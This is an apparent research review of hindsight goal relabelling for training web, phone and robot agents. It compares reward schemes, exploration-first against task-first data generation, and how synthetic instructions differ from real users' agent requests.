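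The probabilities also add up to 1 across the candidate goals, so one goal always ranks highest, even if the only goals that fit are ones nobody would have. NNetNav's labelling prompt has the same weakness because it always produces an instruction. Including "no task" among the candidates fixes this.

### Five forms of reward

After labelling, a method still has to turn the pair of instruction and trajectory into something that changes the agent. Most training updates have roughly this shape:

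$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i w_i\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i \mid g_i)$$

Each weight $w_i$ makes trajectory $\tau_i$ more probable under instruction $g_i$ if it is positive and less probable if it is negative. The methods differ mainly in where this weight comes from. Web and computer-use agents have mostly used the simpler forms. The most complete form comes from robotics, where *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the reward of several attempts at once.

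| Form | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Assertion of success | 1 for every relabelled pair | HSL, before it adds sampling weights |
| Accept-or-reject filter | 1 if a judge accepts the pair, otherwise 0 | BAGEL, NNetNav |
| Sampling weight | A positive number, higher for better or harder pairs | OS-Genesis, HSL |
| Preference pair | Positive for the new instruction, negative for the original one | AgentHER |
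| Recomputed reward | Positive or negative, depending on how other attempts did | Learning from Hindsight |

BAGEL doesn't train on its demonstrations, so there the weight only determines which ones the agent can retrieve.

Asserting that a label is correct and filtering the labelled pairs both amount to a reward of 1 for the pairs that remain. A rejected pair has a weight of 0, so the agent learns nothing from it, not even to avoid what it did. A yes-or-no reward has the same effect in plain imitation. But a filter adds a second check of the label, while HSL relies on the labelling model's list.

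Sampling weights bring back the problem of easy goals. Eysenbach and colleagues weight relabelled data for imitation by $e^{r}/Z(g)$, which accounts for difficulty. OS-Genesis uses GPT-4o's raw score from 1 to 5, so a perfect attempt at opening a settings page (5) is sampled more often than a long booking with one detail wrong (4). HSL's weight also corrects for difficulty, but uses length to measure it.

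AgentHER's preference pairs also have a negative weight, but it applies to the original instruction, so the pairs don't show that one way of carrying out the new instruction is better than another.

### Scoring a whole group under one new instruction

Learning from Hindsight trains vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction and control a robot arm. It builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several attempts at the same instruction and compares them. Attempt $i$ gets an advantage

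$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If every attempt fails, all the advantages are 0 and the group teaches the robot nothing. That is the usual situation for a weak agent.

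In the paper's main example, the robot should put a green container in a bowl. Learning from Hindsight does the following.

1. The robot makes a group of attempts, eight in the simulations. If the average reward is below 0.8, the method relabels the group.
2. It picks one failed attempt at random. A vision-language model (Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters) watches the video and receives a list of the objects in the scene. It writes an instruction of fewer than 20 words for what the robot did, such as "put the tape in the bowl". If the gripper never touched anything, it answers "Nothing", and the method drops the attempt.
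3. In separate queries, the same model scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction, with 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 if it can't tell.
4. The method calculates new advantages from these scores and trains on the group a second time, alongside the original GRPO update.

Suppose the tape clearly ends up in the bowl in two of the eight attempts, and possibly in a third. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and five zeros, with a mean of 0.31. The advantages are about 1.6 for the two successes, 0.4 for the unclear attempt and −0.7 for the failures. The robot could learn nothing about the green container from this group, but it can now learn how to put tape in a bowl and which attempts were bad ways of doing so. Of these methods, this comes closest to defining a reward function, because the new instruction is used to score attempts that it wasn't written for.

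The example also shows a weakness in the 0.5 score. Xu and colleagues introduced it so that an uncertain judgment wouldn't count as a confident success or failure. But advantages are relative to the group, so an unclear attempt still gets a positive weight when most of the group failed and a negative one when most succeeded.

The attempts that GRPO compares must all share one new instruction, because comparing an attempt at "put the tape in the bowl" with an attempt at "lift the mug" would be meaningless. NNetNav's and AgentHER's relabelled trajectories each have their own instruction, so they couldn't be used in GRPO as they are.

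### Correcting for the change of instruction

The robot chose its actions for the green container, and the update treats them as actions for the tape. The exact correction multiplies, for the current step and every step before it, the probability of the action under the new instruction divided by its probability under the old one. Such products collapse over long episodes, since even a ratio of 0.94 per step falls to 0.002 after 100 steps. In the robot data, the median product was $1.9 \times 10^{-12}$, and a tenth of the products carried 69% of the total weight. Xu and colleagues therefore keep only the ratio for the current step:

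$$\rho_t = \frac{p_{\text{now}}(a_t;\, g')}{p_{\text{then}}(a_t;\, g)}$$

Here $p_{\text{then}}$ is the probability the agent gave action $a_t$ under the original instruction $g$ when it made the attempt, and $p_{\text{now}}$ is the probability the agent in training gives the same action, for the same camera image, under the new instruction $g'$. The median ratio was 0.94. The shortcut introduces a bias because it ignores that a robot told to fetch the tape would have reached other positions along the way. But it keeps the updates stable, and the versions with the full product did worse than GRPO without relabeling. The method also caps the size of the relabelled update so that a few bad labels can't dominate training.

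### What the robot experiments found

Xu and colleagues tested Learning from Hindsight in simulation on four sets of ten tasks that changed the object or the goal from the robot's original demonstrations. It matched GRPO's best performance after 6 training steps, compared with about 30 for GRPO. It also kept 70 to 80% of the groups for training, while GRPO kept 20 to 40%. On "close the microwave", which the robot never managed at first, GRPO's success rate stayed at zero, while Learning from Hindsight eventually reached 94%. The robot's early failures on this task included pulling the door open and putting a mug inside, which involved the right objects.

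On a real robot arm, the new method reached 56% success on the green container after 160 attempts, compared with 22% for GRPO. Xu and colleagues ran each method only once on the real arm, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

The controls show that the match between instruction and trajectory was essential. In the clearest test, Xu and colleagues swapped the new instructions between groups but left the trajectories, rewards and advantages unchanged, and success on the microwave task fell from 94% to 0%. Random rewards helped very little, although they also give failed groups nonzero advantages. Rephrasing the original instruction while keeping the rewards also helped very little, as did having the vision-language model score attempts at the original instruction.

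The match between instruction and trajectory matters much less when demonstrations only go into a prompt. Murty and colleagues tested BAGEL on ToolQA with the instructions shuffled among the retrieved demonstrations. The agent scored 40.9 without demonstrations, 41.4 with shuffled ones and 42.2 with correctly matched ones. Some of the small gain came just from examples of valid actions.

Xu and colleagues also compared their method with one that only imitates relabelled attempts, using a contrastive loss. After 20 training steps on one set of tasks, the imitation method succeeded 1.5% of the time, compared with 22.8% for GRPO and 29.1% for Learning from Hindsight. This suggests that relabelled attempts are more useful when the agent also learns which of them were worse. But the comparison covers only one adapted method on one set of tasks, and HSL shows that imitating relabelled data can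 work well alongside correct demonstrations.

The "Nothing" and "unsure" answers and the list of objects all helped, but some labels were still wrong. In one example, the robot was told to put a wine bottle in a bowl, and the vision-language model labelled the action as pouring out the contents.

*Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* uses a similar approach for agents that navigate by camera. A model writes a new instruction for the whole route, a further check tests whether the instruction's meaning fits the route, and the agent trains on its own recent attempts.

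A web version of Learning from Hindsight would need several attempts at one instruction from the same starting state. This is easy on WebArena's copied sites, which can be reset, but hard in a live shop, where the first attempt may leave something in the cart. The robot experiments also always had a reliable reward for the original task, from the simulator or from a person watching the arm. On a live website, a model would have to judge the original task too, so both parts of the update could be wrong.

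### Who trains a reward model

None of the following methods trains a separate reward model. NNetNav's "outcome reward model" and OS-Genesis's "trajectory reward model" are existing language models with a grading prompt. BAGEL's filter, AgentHER's judges and the scoring step in Learning from Hindsight work the same way. HSL relies on its labelling model, and the older robotics methods take their rewards from the simulator.

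*Scaling Autonomous Agents via Automatic Reward Modeling And Planning* (2025) trains a reward model for agents, including one that plays ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science. A language model produces a trajectory that completes a task, such as making green paint. Given the task and this trajectory, it then writes a version that misses some of the requirements. The reward model trains on both kinds of trajectory.

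Relabelled demonstrations alone can't train such a model, because a model that always returned 1 would fit them perfectly. The training data must also include failures. AgentHER has them because each original instruction is paired with a trajectory that didn't satisfy it. Learning from Hindsight produces them whenever one attempt in a group satisfies the new instruction and another doesn't.

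## Do agents trained this way beat agents trained on tasks written first?

Usually, but by less than the headline numbers suggest. BAGEL, NNetNav and OS-Genesis all come with an experiment in which one model produces data both ways, by exploring first and by writing the tasks first. Exploring first won almost every time. Its lead is wide on the toy pages of MiniWoB++, but on AndroidWorld and WebArena it is often ten tasks or fewer, and it shrank by about half when another team reported the AndroidWorld comparison in 2026. (The gains that HSL and AgentHER got from relabelled attempts don't settle the matter, because both methods start from given tasks.)

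### BAGEL and the value of round trips

Murty and colleagues tested BAGEL on the ten MiniWoB++ tasks that PaLM 2 found hardest without demonstrations, with 50 random variations of each. Both orders had the same budget, 60 explored episodes or 60 written instructions. Without any demonstrations the agent scored 46.8 out of 100. With them, it scored as follows:

| Where BAGEL starts | One pass | Up to five rounds |
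|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 52.0 | 56.0 |
| Exploration | 53.0 | 61.0 |

Exploring first raised the score by one point with a single pass and by five points with repeated rounds. Repeating rounds added four points to the task-first version and eight to the exploration-first version, so it helped more than exploring first did. Each score is an average over 500 episodes, and chance could easily produce a three-point gap between two versions.

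BAGEL's rounds also make the comparison less clear, because any demonstration it accepts after the first round comes from an attempt at a written instruction, not from exploration.

On ToolQA, a question-answering benchmark, starting from written tasks seems to have worked better than exploring first. Exploring first raised the score from 40.9 without demonstrations to 42.2, while starting from written questions raised it by just over 2 points, which Murty and colleagues report as their main ToolQA result. A plausible reason is that a language model can predict what people ask of a database more easily than how an unfamiliar date picker behaves.

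The gains on MiniWoB++ were largest on tasks that required knowing the interface, at about 20 points for choosing a date, playing tic-tac-toe and using an autocomplete field. Booking a flight, which takes 8 to 20 actions, improved only from 5% to 15%.

### NNetNav against written tasks

NNetNav has the best-controlled comparison of the three. GPT-4o-mini collected the data for both the task-first and NNetNav versions, the same judge filtered both datasets, and Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the same number of demonstrations from each. In the task-first version, GPT-4o-mini received a landing page and a persona and wrote 50 instructions per WebArena site and 80 per MiniWoB++ page. In the NNetNav version, it explored for the same number of episodes. Murty and colleagues added a third version that kept NNetNav's instructions but discarded the trajectories and had GPT-4o-mini attempt the instructions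 from scratch.

| Training data | MiniWoB++ (mean reward, 0 to 1) | WebArena (success) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 1.0% |
| Task-first | 0.28 | 4.2% |
| NNetNav's instructions, new attempts | 0.36 | 6.0% |
| NNetNav | 0.48 | 7.2% |

The paper's text gives NNetNav's lead over task-first data as 12 points on MiniWoB++ and 1.2 points on WebArena, but those are the gaps to the version with new attempts. The correct leads are 20 and 3.0 points.

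The version with new attempts helps explain the lead. On WebArena, NNetNav's instructions account for 1.8 of the 3.0 points and its explored trajectories for the other 1.2. On MiniWoB++, the instructions account for 8 points and the trajectories for 12. The trajectories' share may be overstated, because Murty and colleagues describe no filter for the new attempts, so the agent trained on them may also have imitated failures.

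The 20-point gap on MiniWoB++ is too wide to be luck, since it was measured over 160 episodes (eight tasks with 20 variations each). Task-first training didn't help at all there, which fits the BAGEL paper's explanation that the tasks a model imagines for these pages aren't the ones the pages were built for.

The WebArena result is harder to assess because the description of this experiment doesn't include the number of tasks. If the agents attempted all 812 tasks, the agent trained on tasks written first completed about 34 and the agent trained with NNetNav about 58. But another experiment in the same paper suggests that the test may have been much smaller.

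In that experiment, Llama 3.1 8B did its own exploring, labelling and judging, then trained on the 302 demonstrations it had produced. Its success on WebArena rose from 1.0% to 5.3%. This result is important because no larger model took part, so the agent can't simply have picked up a teacher's skills. However, the whole gain came from two sites. The score rose from 3.8% to 15.4% on the shopping site and from zero to 7.1% on the map site, and stayed at zero on the other three. These percentages match a rise from 1 to 4 successes in 26 shopping tasks, and from 0 to 1 in 14 map tasks. The overall score of 5.3% then implies about 95 tasks in total, with successes rising from one to five. If the comparison of the two orders used the same tasks, 4.2% against 7.2% means roughly four successes against seven.

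### NNetNav at full scale

Murty and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the full dataset, this time without a task-first version for comparison. The agent trained on the WebArena part completed 16.3% of all 812 WebArena tasks, up from 1.0%. The agent trained on the live sites completed 35.2% of 557 WebVoyager tasks, up from 4.4%. Both results were slightly better than GPT-4's at the time (14.1% and 33.5%). Other 7B agents trained on machine-made data scored between 2.5% and 10.5% on WebArena, but they started from different models, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether it is better to write the tasks first or afterward.

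Much of the gain may have come from the larger model that produced the data. Wizwand's list of published scores, *Web Agent Navigation on WebArena (test)*, puts untrained Llama 3.1 70B at 17.1%. That model generated NNetNav's data, and the 8B agent trained on it scored slightly lower. Training a small model on a large model's behavior would probably have helped whether the tasks were written before or after that behavior was recorded.

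The true gain on WebVoyager is probably somewhat smaller than 31 points, because the judge, GPT-4V, probably passed more of the trained agent's failures than the untrained model's. Rosset and colleagues found that the benchmark's judge passes at least 45% of failed attempts. It was much less lenient with the untrained model, passing only 4.4% of all its attempts, but an untrained 8B model mostly fails in obvious ways. A trained agent gets to the right site and the right sort of page before it goes wrong, and those failures are easier to mistake for successes.

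The training partly carried over to sites the agent had never explored. The agent scored 28.1% on WebVoyager after training only on WebArena's copies of websites, and 9.5% on WebArena after training only on the live sites.

Murty and colleagues read through failed runs and found that the agents clicked and searched competently but got into loops and took redundant steps. Detours in the exploration data may have contributed, although small models also do this without such training.

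### OS-Genesis against two baselines

Sun and colleagues built two task-first baselines with GPT-4o, which OS-Genesis also uses. In the simpler baseline, GPT-4o received the opening screens of an app or website and some example tasks, then wrote instructions and attempted them. In the extended baseline, it also wrote more instructions based on random samples of the earlier ones. OS-Genesis and the simpler baseline each supplied 1,000 trajectories, and the extended baseline 1,500.

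These are the results for Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open model that had already seen some data from graphical interfaces. The percentages convert to the following numbers of completed tasks:

| Training data | AndroidWorld (112 tasks) | WebArena (241 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18 |
| Task-first | 7 | 17 |
| Task-first, extended | 11 | 13 |
| OS-Genesis | about 20 | 26 |

As Sun and colleagues report, OS-Genesis nearly doubled the AndroidWorld score of task-driven methods, but that was a gain of only about nine tasks. Two equally good agents would differ by that much by chance roughly one time in ten. On WebArena, where each of the 241 task templates had one run, OS-Genesis also led by nine tasks, which would happen by chance about one time in six.

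On WebArena, both kinds of task-first training left Qwen2-VL-7B slightly worse than no training, which accounts for part of OS-Genesis's lead over those baselines. With OS-Genesis training, the model completed eight more tasks than it did untrained. On the shopping site, though, OS-Genesis training lowered its success rate from 12.5% to 7.1%.

The better evidence is that the result repeats. Sun and colleagues also trained two InternVL2 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and OS-Genesis beat the stronger baseline by 9 and 13 tasks on AndroidWorld and by 5 and 7 on WebArena. Across the three models, OS-Genesis won all six comparisons. They aren't independent, because all three models were trained on the same synthetic data and tested on the same tasks, but chance alone would be unlikely to produce the same winner every time.

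Results were similar on AndroidControl, which tests whether an agent's next action matches the one a person took in a recording of phone use. Given only the overall instruction, Qwen2-VL-7B matched 44.5% of actions after OS-Genesis training and 39.4% after the extended baseline. When it also received a description of the step, it matched 74.2% and 71.5%, a smaller gap.

Sun and colleagues also compared OS-Genesis with 1,000 human trajectories from AndroidControl's training set. Agents trained on the synthetic data reached over 80% of the success rate of agents trained on the human data. This figure is only a rough guide to the quality of the synthetic trajectories, because the human data has an advantage on AndroidControl, which it comes from, and the synthetic data has an advantage on AndroidWorld, the environment OS-Genesis explored.

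### The AndroidWorld comparison in 2026

In March 2026, Shao and colleagues compared their own method, HATS, with OS-Genesis and the same two baselines. The table shows the AndroidWorld success rates from both papers, with the better of the two task-first baselines from each.

| Agent | Sun and colleagues: task-first | Sun and colleagues: OS-Genesis | Shao and colleagues: task-first | Shao and colleagues: OS-Genesis |
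|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-4B | 7.1% | 15.2% | 7.9% | 11.3% |
| InternVL2-8B | 5.4% | 17.0% | 6.3% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.8% | 17.4% | 10.4% | 11.5% |

Exploring first still scores higher in all three rows, but its average lead falls from about 9 points to about 4, and for Qwen2-VL-7B the lead is a single task. The task-first scores hardly changed, while those for OS-Genesis dropped. Shao and colleagues were trying to beat OS-Genesis, so they had no reason to make it look good. But scores at this scale normally vary by a few tasks between runs, and the lead Sun and colleagues originally reported was small enough for that to matter.

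HATS itself scored 22.6% to 24.4% with the same three models. Like OS-Genesis, it explores first, but it also seeks out confusing interface elements and replays each instruction to check it. The gap between the two methods is larger than the gap between OS-Genesis and the task-first baselines.

The task-first and OS-Genesis scores for individual WebArena sites match those Sun and colleagues published to the second decimal. Shao and colleagues apparently copied them, so the WebArena half of this comparison isn't a replication. The two groups' setups also seem to differ. Untrained Qwen2-VL-7B scored 1.3% across three sites in Shao and colleagues' runs, but between 5% and 6.4% on each of those sites in Sun and colleagues' runs.

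### What else differed besides the order

On the web, the two agents trained on equal numbers of trajectories, but the simple baseline's averaged 8.7 steps and those of OS-Genesis 4.5. The baseline agent therefore trained on about twice as many steps and still did worse. That would be strong evidence for OS-Genesis only if the extra steps were good, and they may not have been. Wei and colleagues argue that task-first data leans toward easy tasks, because the model fails the hard ones. Easy tasks ought to produce short trajectories, so the length of the baseline's suggests that GPT-4o was often lost. On phones, both kinds of trajectory averaged 5.6 steps, so length can't explain the result there.

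OS-Genesis and its baselines probably handled failures differently too. NNetNav's judge filtered both kinds of data, but OS-Genesis describes no equivalent of its trajectory reward model for the baselines. Its experiment therefore compares two whole pipelines, which differ in more than whether the task was written first. The instructions also differed. Those in OS-Genesis averaged 18 words for phone tasks, against fewer than 10 for the baselines, because its prompt asks for specific details. A task-first prompt that asked for the same details might have closed some of the gap.

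Using the same generator for both orders is good practice, because otherwise the better model would win. But it makes each result depend on that generator, and PaLM 2, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o are all old models by now. A stronger model would complete more of the tasks it writes, which should help the task-first side most. It would also explore with more purpose and write more accurate labels, which should help the hindsight side. These experiments don't show which effect is larger.

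### Go-Browse combines the two orders

*Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) writes the task first, but for a page that an agent has already found by exploring. It keeps a list of the pages discovered on a site and works through them one at a time.

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet starts on the chosen page and browses for up to 15 steps. It looks for neighboring pages and proposes tasks that lead to them. Claude and GPT-4o also propose things a user might do on the page itself.
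2. Claude attempts each task up to three times, and a judge based on GPT-4o checks the results. Tasks without a single success drop out.
3. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, attempt the remaining tasks. Each task gets two attempts that start on the chosen page and two that start on the site's root page, such as the home page.
4. Any new page that turned up along the way joins the list.

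This deals with two of the objections to task-first collection. The instructions can refer to pages deep inside the site, and the attempts in step 2 filter out most of the instructions that are impossible. Weak models also succeed more often because they start on the right page and don't have to find it. Collecting 9,504 successful trajectories on WebArena cost about $976.

Gandhi and Neubig trained Qwen2.5-7B on the Go-Browse data and, with the same settings, on NNetNav's WebArena data. The untrained model completed 8.3% of WebArena tasks, the NNetNav version 18.8% and the Go-Browse version 21.7%. The datasets are similar in size, at about 39,000 steps for Go-Browse and 45,000 for NNetNav. The 2.9-point lead is about 24 of the 812 tasks, and the largest gains were on the shop's administration panel (11 points) and the forum (7 points).

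Go-Browse's 2.9-point lead is not strong evidence for its procedure, because a much more capable model generated its data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Go-Browse used, completes 45% of WebArena tasks, and NNetNav's Llama 3.1 70B completes about 17%.

### Where the benchmarks stand now

All of these scores are low by current standards. The best OS-Genesis agent reached 17.4% on AndroidWorld. On the same benchmark, *OpenMobile* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 73.7% for UI-Venus-1.5, an agent with 8 billion parameters, and 60.3% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 47.6% without extra training.

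ColorBrowserAgent led Wizwand's *Autonomous Web Navigation on WebArena 812 tasks* in January 2026 with 71.2%, not far below the graduate students' 78%. Wizwand's other WebArena list, from April, shows an untrained 9B model (Qwen3.5-9B) at 31%, almost twice NNetNav's 16.3%. Wizwand's *Browser Use on WebVoyager* lists 90.6% for an agent based on GPT-5 and 78.2% for MolmoWeb-8B, an open model. Newer models have come out since, so the best scores are probably higher today.

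Small score differences between such lists mean little, because the software around the model changes the result. For example, GPT-4o-mini scores 13.6% on WebArena in Wizwand's April list and 19.3% in Gandhi and Neubig's tests. On *WebArena-Pro*, a harder 2026 benchmark with 300 tasks in 20 web applications, the best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) completed 37.0% of the tasks, and no open model completed more than 27.7%.

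With starting models this strong, the old comparisons don't tell a developer how much exploration data would add today. Cheng and colleagues come closest to an answer. They explored phone apps with a random walk, merged the recordings into one map of each app, and had a model write tasks from a screen, its neighbors and related functions elsewhere in the app. They then trained agents on 1,500 trajectories from each of three pipelines and tested them on AndroidWorld:

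| Source of the tasks | Success |
|---|---|
| OS-Genesis | 34.1% |
| One exploration episode at a time, with OpenMobile's prompt | 45.3% |
| OpenMobile's map of the whole app | 48.3% |

Most of the improvement over OS-Genesis appeared even without the map, which suggests that most of the gain came from the prompt and the longer stretch of context. Who carried out the tasks mattered just as much. The agent reached 44.8% when a strong expert model performed them all, but 33.8% when it trained over three rounds on its own successes, a recent method similar to NNetNav's self-training. The best result, 48.3%, came from letting the agent act until a monitor detected a mistake and then handing over to the expert.

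All three pipelines explore before writing tasks, so the experiment doesn't compare them with a task-first pipeline. It does show why exploring the benchmark's own apps helps. Cheng and colleagues removed the synthetic instructions that most resembled AndroidWorld's test tasks. Removing the most similar 10% made little difference, so the agent wasn't just memorizing near-copies of the test. Removing the most similar 40% hurt much more than removing a random 40%, because the agent never got to practice the apps' core functions, such as creating a calendar event.

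## Do relabelled goals match what real users ask for?

Relabelled goals seem to match real requests only in part, though nobody has compared the two directly. Researchers wrote the benchmark tasks used to test these agents so far. The papers on NNetNav, OS-Genesis and AgentHER compare their instructions with benchmark goals, other synthetic instructions or tasks that people wrote for a dataset, but not with requests that people sent to a working agent. Data on such requests, public since late 2025, shows that people often ask agents to work in their documents, email and other accounts, which exploring agents rarely enter.

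### Four properties of a good instruction

Papers on synthetic tasks tend to treat four different properties as one.

| Property | What it requires | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | An agent could carry out the instruction on that site, with that account | Judge scores and human checks of labels |
| Natural-sounding | A person might phrase a request that way | Instruction length, and prompts that ask for it |
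| Diverse | The set covers many kinds of task | Distances between instructions, counts of clusters |
| Distributed like real requests | Each kind of task is about as common in the set as among users | None |

A set of instructions can be feasible, natural and diverse without matching what real users ask for. For example, a thousand well-phrased questions about a shop's delivery zones, gift-wrapping and privacy settings would not represent its customers' requests, because most customers want to find a product.

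Zhai, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentEvolver*, express the fourth property in a formula. They assume a target distribution $p_{\text{target}}(g)$, which gives the probability that a user brings task $g$. The agent should maximize

$$J_{\text{target}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{g \sim p_{\text{target}}}\big[V^{\pi_\theta}(g)\big]$$

where $V^{\pi_\theta}(g)$ is the reward that the agent can expect on task $g$. Exploration and labelling produce a different distribution, $p_{\text{train}}(g)$. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of shopping tasks and 20% of document tasks. On a set with four shopping tasks for every document task, it scores 68%. If users want the opposite mix, the same agent scores 32%. (The prior over goals in inverse reinforcement learning, $p(g)$, is the same kind of quantity.)

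### What length and distance measure

Sun and colleagues report that OS-Genesis instructions for phone tasks average 18.0 words, against 18.7 for human-written ones. Its web instructions average 19.7 words, with no human figure for comparison. Similar length is weak evidence that the instructions sound natural, because the prompt's demand for specific details largely determines the length. People also wrote the human instructions for a research dataset, AndroidControl, and may have spelled out more than they would for their own phones.

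To measure diversity, Sun and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a model that turns a sentence into a vector, and averaged the cosine distance between instructions. For $N$ instructions with vectors $e_i$, this is

$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{\lVert e_i \rVert\, \lVert e_j \rVert}\right)$$

OS-Genesis had a higher $D$ than the task-first datasets on both phones and the web, but $D$ only measures how spread out the instructions are. Two datasets can have the same $D$ without sharing any kind of task. A higher $D$ isn't always more realistic either, since real requests cluster around a few popular tasks.

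By the same measure, the actions in human trajectories were less diverse than those in OS-Genesis trajectories, although the human instructions were highly diverse. Sun and colleagues explain that people rely on a few familiar actions, and they consider the variety in OS-Genesis an advantage because OS-Genesis explores more of the interface. That variety may be an advantage for training, but an agent that gets lost also takes unusual actions, so some of it could come from detours.

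### Why human-written tasks trained worse agents

One OS-Genesis experiment suggests that synthetic instructions are better than human ones. Sun and colleagues took 500 human-written tasks from AndroidControl, chosen to match the apps in AndroidWorld, and had GPT-4o attempt them. They trained two models on the attempts, and these did worse than agents trained on the same amount of OS-Genesis data.

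The result depends heavily on GPT-4o, which completed only 23.7% of AndroidWorld tasks when Sun and colleagues tested it. If it completes a quarter of the human-written tasks and half of the ones it wrote itself, a dataset of 500 trajectories would contain 125 successes with the human-written tasks and 250 with its own. The dataset built from its own tasks would probably train a better agent, even if nobody would ever ask for those tasks.

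Sun and colleagues offer two explanations that fit this reading. Some human-written tasks didn't match the state of the emulated phone, and GPT-4o sometimes misunderstood what the writer meant. Real requests would have both problems. For example, "Tell Anna I'm running late" is an ordinary request, but it fails on a phone with no contact called Anna.

The experiment shows which instructions GPT-4o could turn into useful training data in that environment. Measuring how closely the instructions match what real users ask for would require having people carry out both sets of tasks, so that the demonstrations were equally good, and then testing the trained agents on real users' requests.

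### Intents, personas and clusters

NNetNav's evidence of variety is the number of intents per site. GPT-4o wrote each site's list of intents from the instructions themselves and then sorted the same instructions into it, so the list can't show which intents are missing. If no explorer ever returned a product, for example, "return a product" would not be on the list.

The personas in the exploration prompt are meant to imitate a range of users. Murty and colleagues used 16 per WebArena site in their smaller experiments. This makes sense because what people ask for depends on who they are. Among users of Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, 43% of students' requests were about learning and research. For people in hospitality and tourism, the figure was 7%, and 35% of their requests were about travel. But a realistic mix of requests also requires knowing how many users of each kind a site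 has, and NNetNav's personas are only meant to be plausible.

AgentHER has the most detailed analysis, in which Ding sorted goals into 18 clusters of similar tasks. The 2,144 relabelled goals covered 14 clusters, while the goals of the 500 successful runs covered 11. Three clusters, such as comparing price ranges, appeared only among the relabelled goals. The entropy of the mix rose from 1.83 to 2.47, equivalent to going from about 6 equally common clusters to about 12. Part of this increase could come from sample size, since a kind of task that makes up 0.3% of all goals has a 22% chance of being absent from a sample of 500 but almost no chance of being absent from 2,144.

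Ding also reports a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.31 between the relabelled goals and the benchmark goals that an agent had completed. This measure is 0 for identical mixes and at most 0.69 in the units Ding uses for entropy. He takes the gap as a sign that the relabelled goals add something new, which is reasonable if the aim is to supplement the successes. But the gap could mean either that relabelling recovered things users want or that it moved further away from them, and only a comparison with real requests could show which.

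### What people ask an agent to do

The best public data on real requests comes from Comet, which the AI search company Perplexity released in July 2025. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) classified all agent requests made up to October 22 by a random sample of 100,000 people who had used Comet's agent. They counted a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in an outside application.

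The table compares their results with a rough estimate for NNetNav's 10,272 demonstrations. The estimate assigns each of the 20 sites to one topic and assumes that demonstrations are spread evenly across the five copied sites and evenly across the 15 live ones.

| Topic | Comet requests | NNetNav (estimate) | NNetNav sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 36% | 22% | GitHub, copies of a code host and a shop's administration panel |
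| Learning and research | 21% | 22% | arXiv, Coursera, Google Search, Hugging Face, Wolfram Alpha, Cambridge Dictionary |
| Media and entertainment | 16% | 16% | BBC News, ESPN, copy of Reddit |
| Shopping | 10% | 16% | Amazon, Apple, copy of a shop |
| Jobs and careers | 7% | 0% | None |
| Travel and leisure | 7% | 20% | Booking, Google Flights, Google Maps, copy of a map site |
| Other | 3% | 4% | Allrecipes |

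At this level the two mixes are fairly similar. About a fifth of the demonstrations would have to change topic for the two to match. But these broad topics hide most of the difference. Comet's productivity requests are mainly about documents, account settings, email and spreadsheets, while NNetNav's productivity sites are for managing code and running a shop.

The difference is much clearer site by site. Google's document editors account for 12.0% of Comet requests, email for 11.2%, LinkedIn for 9.4% and messaging services for 2.5%. Together, these services, which normally require the user's account, make up 35% of all requests. Only four of NNetNav's 15 live sites (Amazon, Google Maps, Coursera and GitHub) have more than 1% of requests each, and those four add up to 9.6%. The other 11 have less than 1% each, so all 15 account for at most about 21%.

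A proper comparison would require sorting the NNetNav instructions into the 90 tasks that Yang and colleagues use. Both the instructions and the task list are public, so this would take little work.

### What the ban on logins leaves out

NNetNav bans its agent from logging in or submitting content on live sites, and Murty and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the tasks it can discover. The ban is sensible, since an agent exploring someone's mailbox without an instruction could send or delete messages, but it excludes much of what people delegate. On Coursera, for example, the exploration prompt includes an instruction not to click "Enroll". Among requests to Comet about courses, 73% involve help with exercises, which usually requires being enrolled.

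The ban has a limited effect on shopping and travel tasks. Of the Comet requests about goods, 72% include searching or filtering products, 20% include adding something to the cart, and fewer than 5% include a purchase. Booking appears in 9.5% of flight requests and 5.5% of lodging requests. An agent that can only look things up and fill a cart could handle most of these requests, so a label such as "Add the blue mug to my cart" is fairly realistic.

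Copied sites and emulated phones partly solve the problem, because an agent can post or send messages there without touching anyone's data. An agent could explore a mailbox of invented emails in the same way, though someone would have to make the emails realistic.

### How far to trust the usage data

The Comet figures also differ from $p_{\text{target}}$. The sample excludes business accounts and consists of early adopters. In a separate survey of such users, the typical respondent was a man of 35 or older who worked full-time in technology. The study period included the start of the school year and a promotion to university students, which probably inflated the share of coursework. The classifier that sorted the requests agreed with a human-checked sample on 89% of topics and 81% of tasks. Some email and calendar requests ran through direct connections to those services, so the agent didn't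 have to click anything.

Another problem with any log of this kind is that people ask an agent for what they think it can do. Purchases may be rare because users didn't trust the 2025 agent with their money, in which case a better agent would receive different requests. Even during the study, the mix of requests shifted from travel and media toward productivity, learning and careers.

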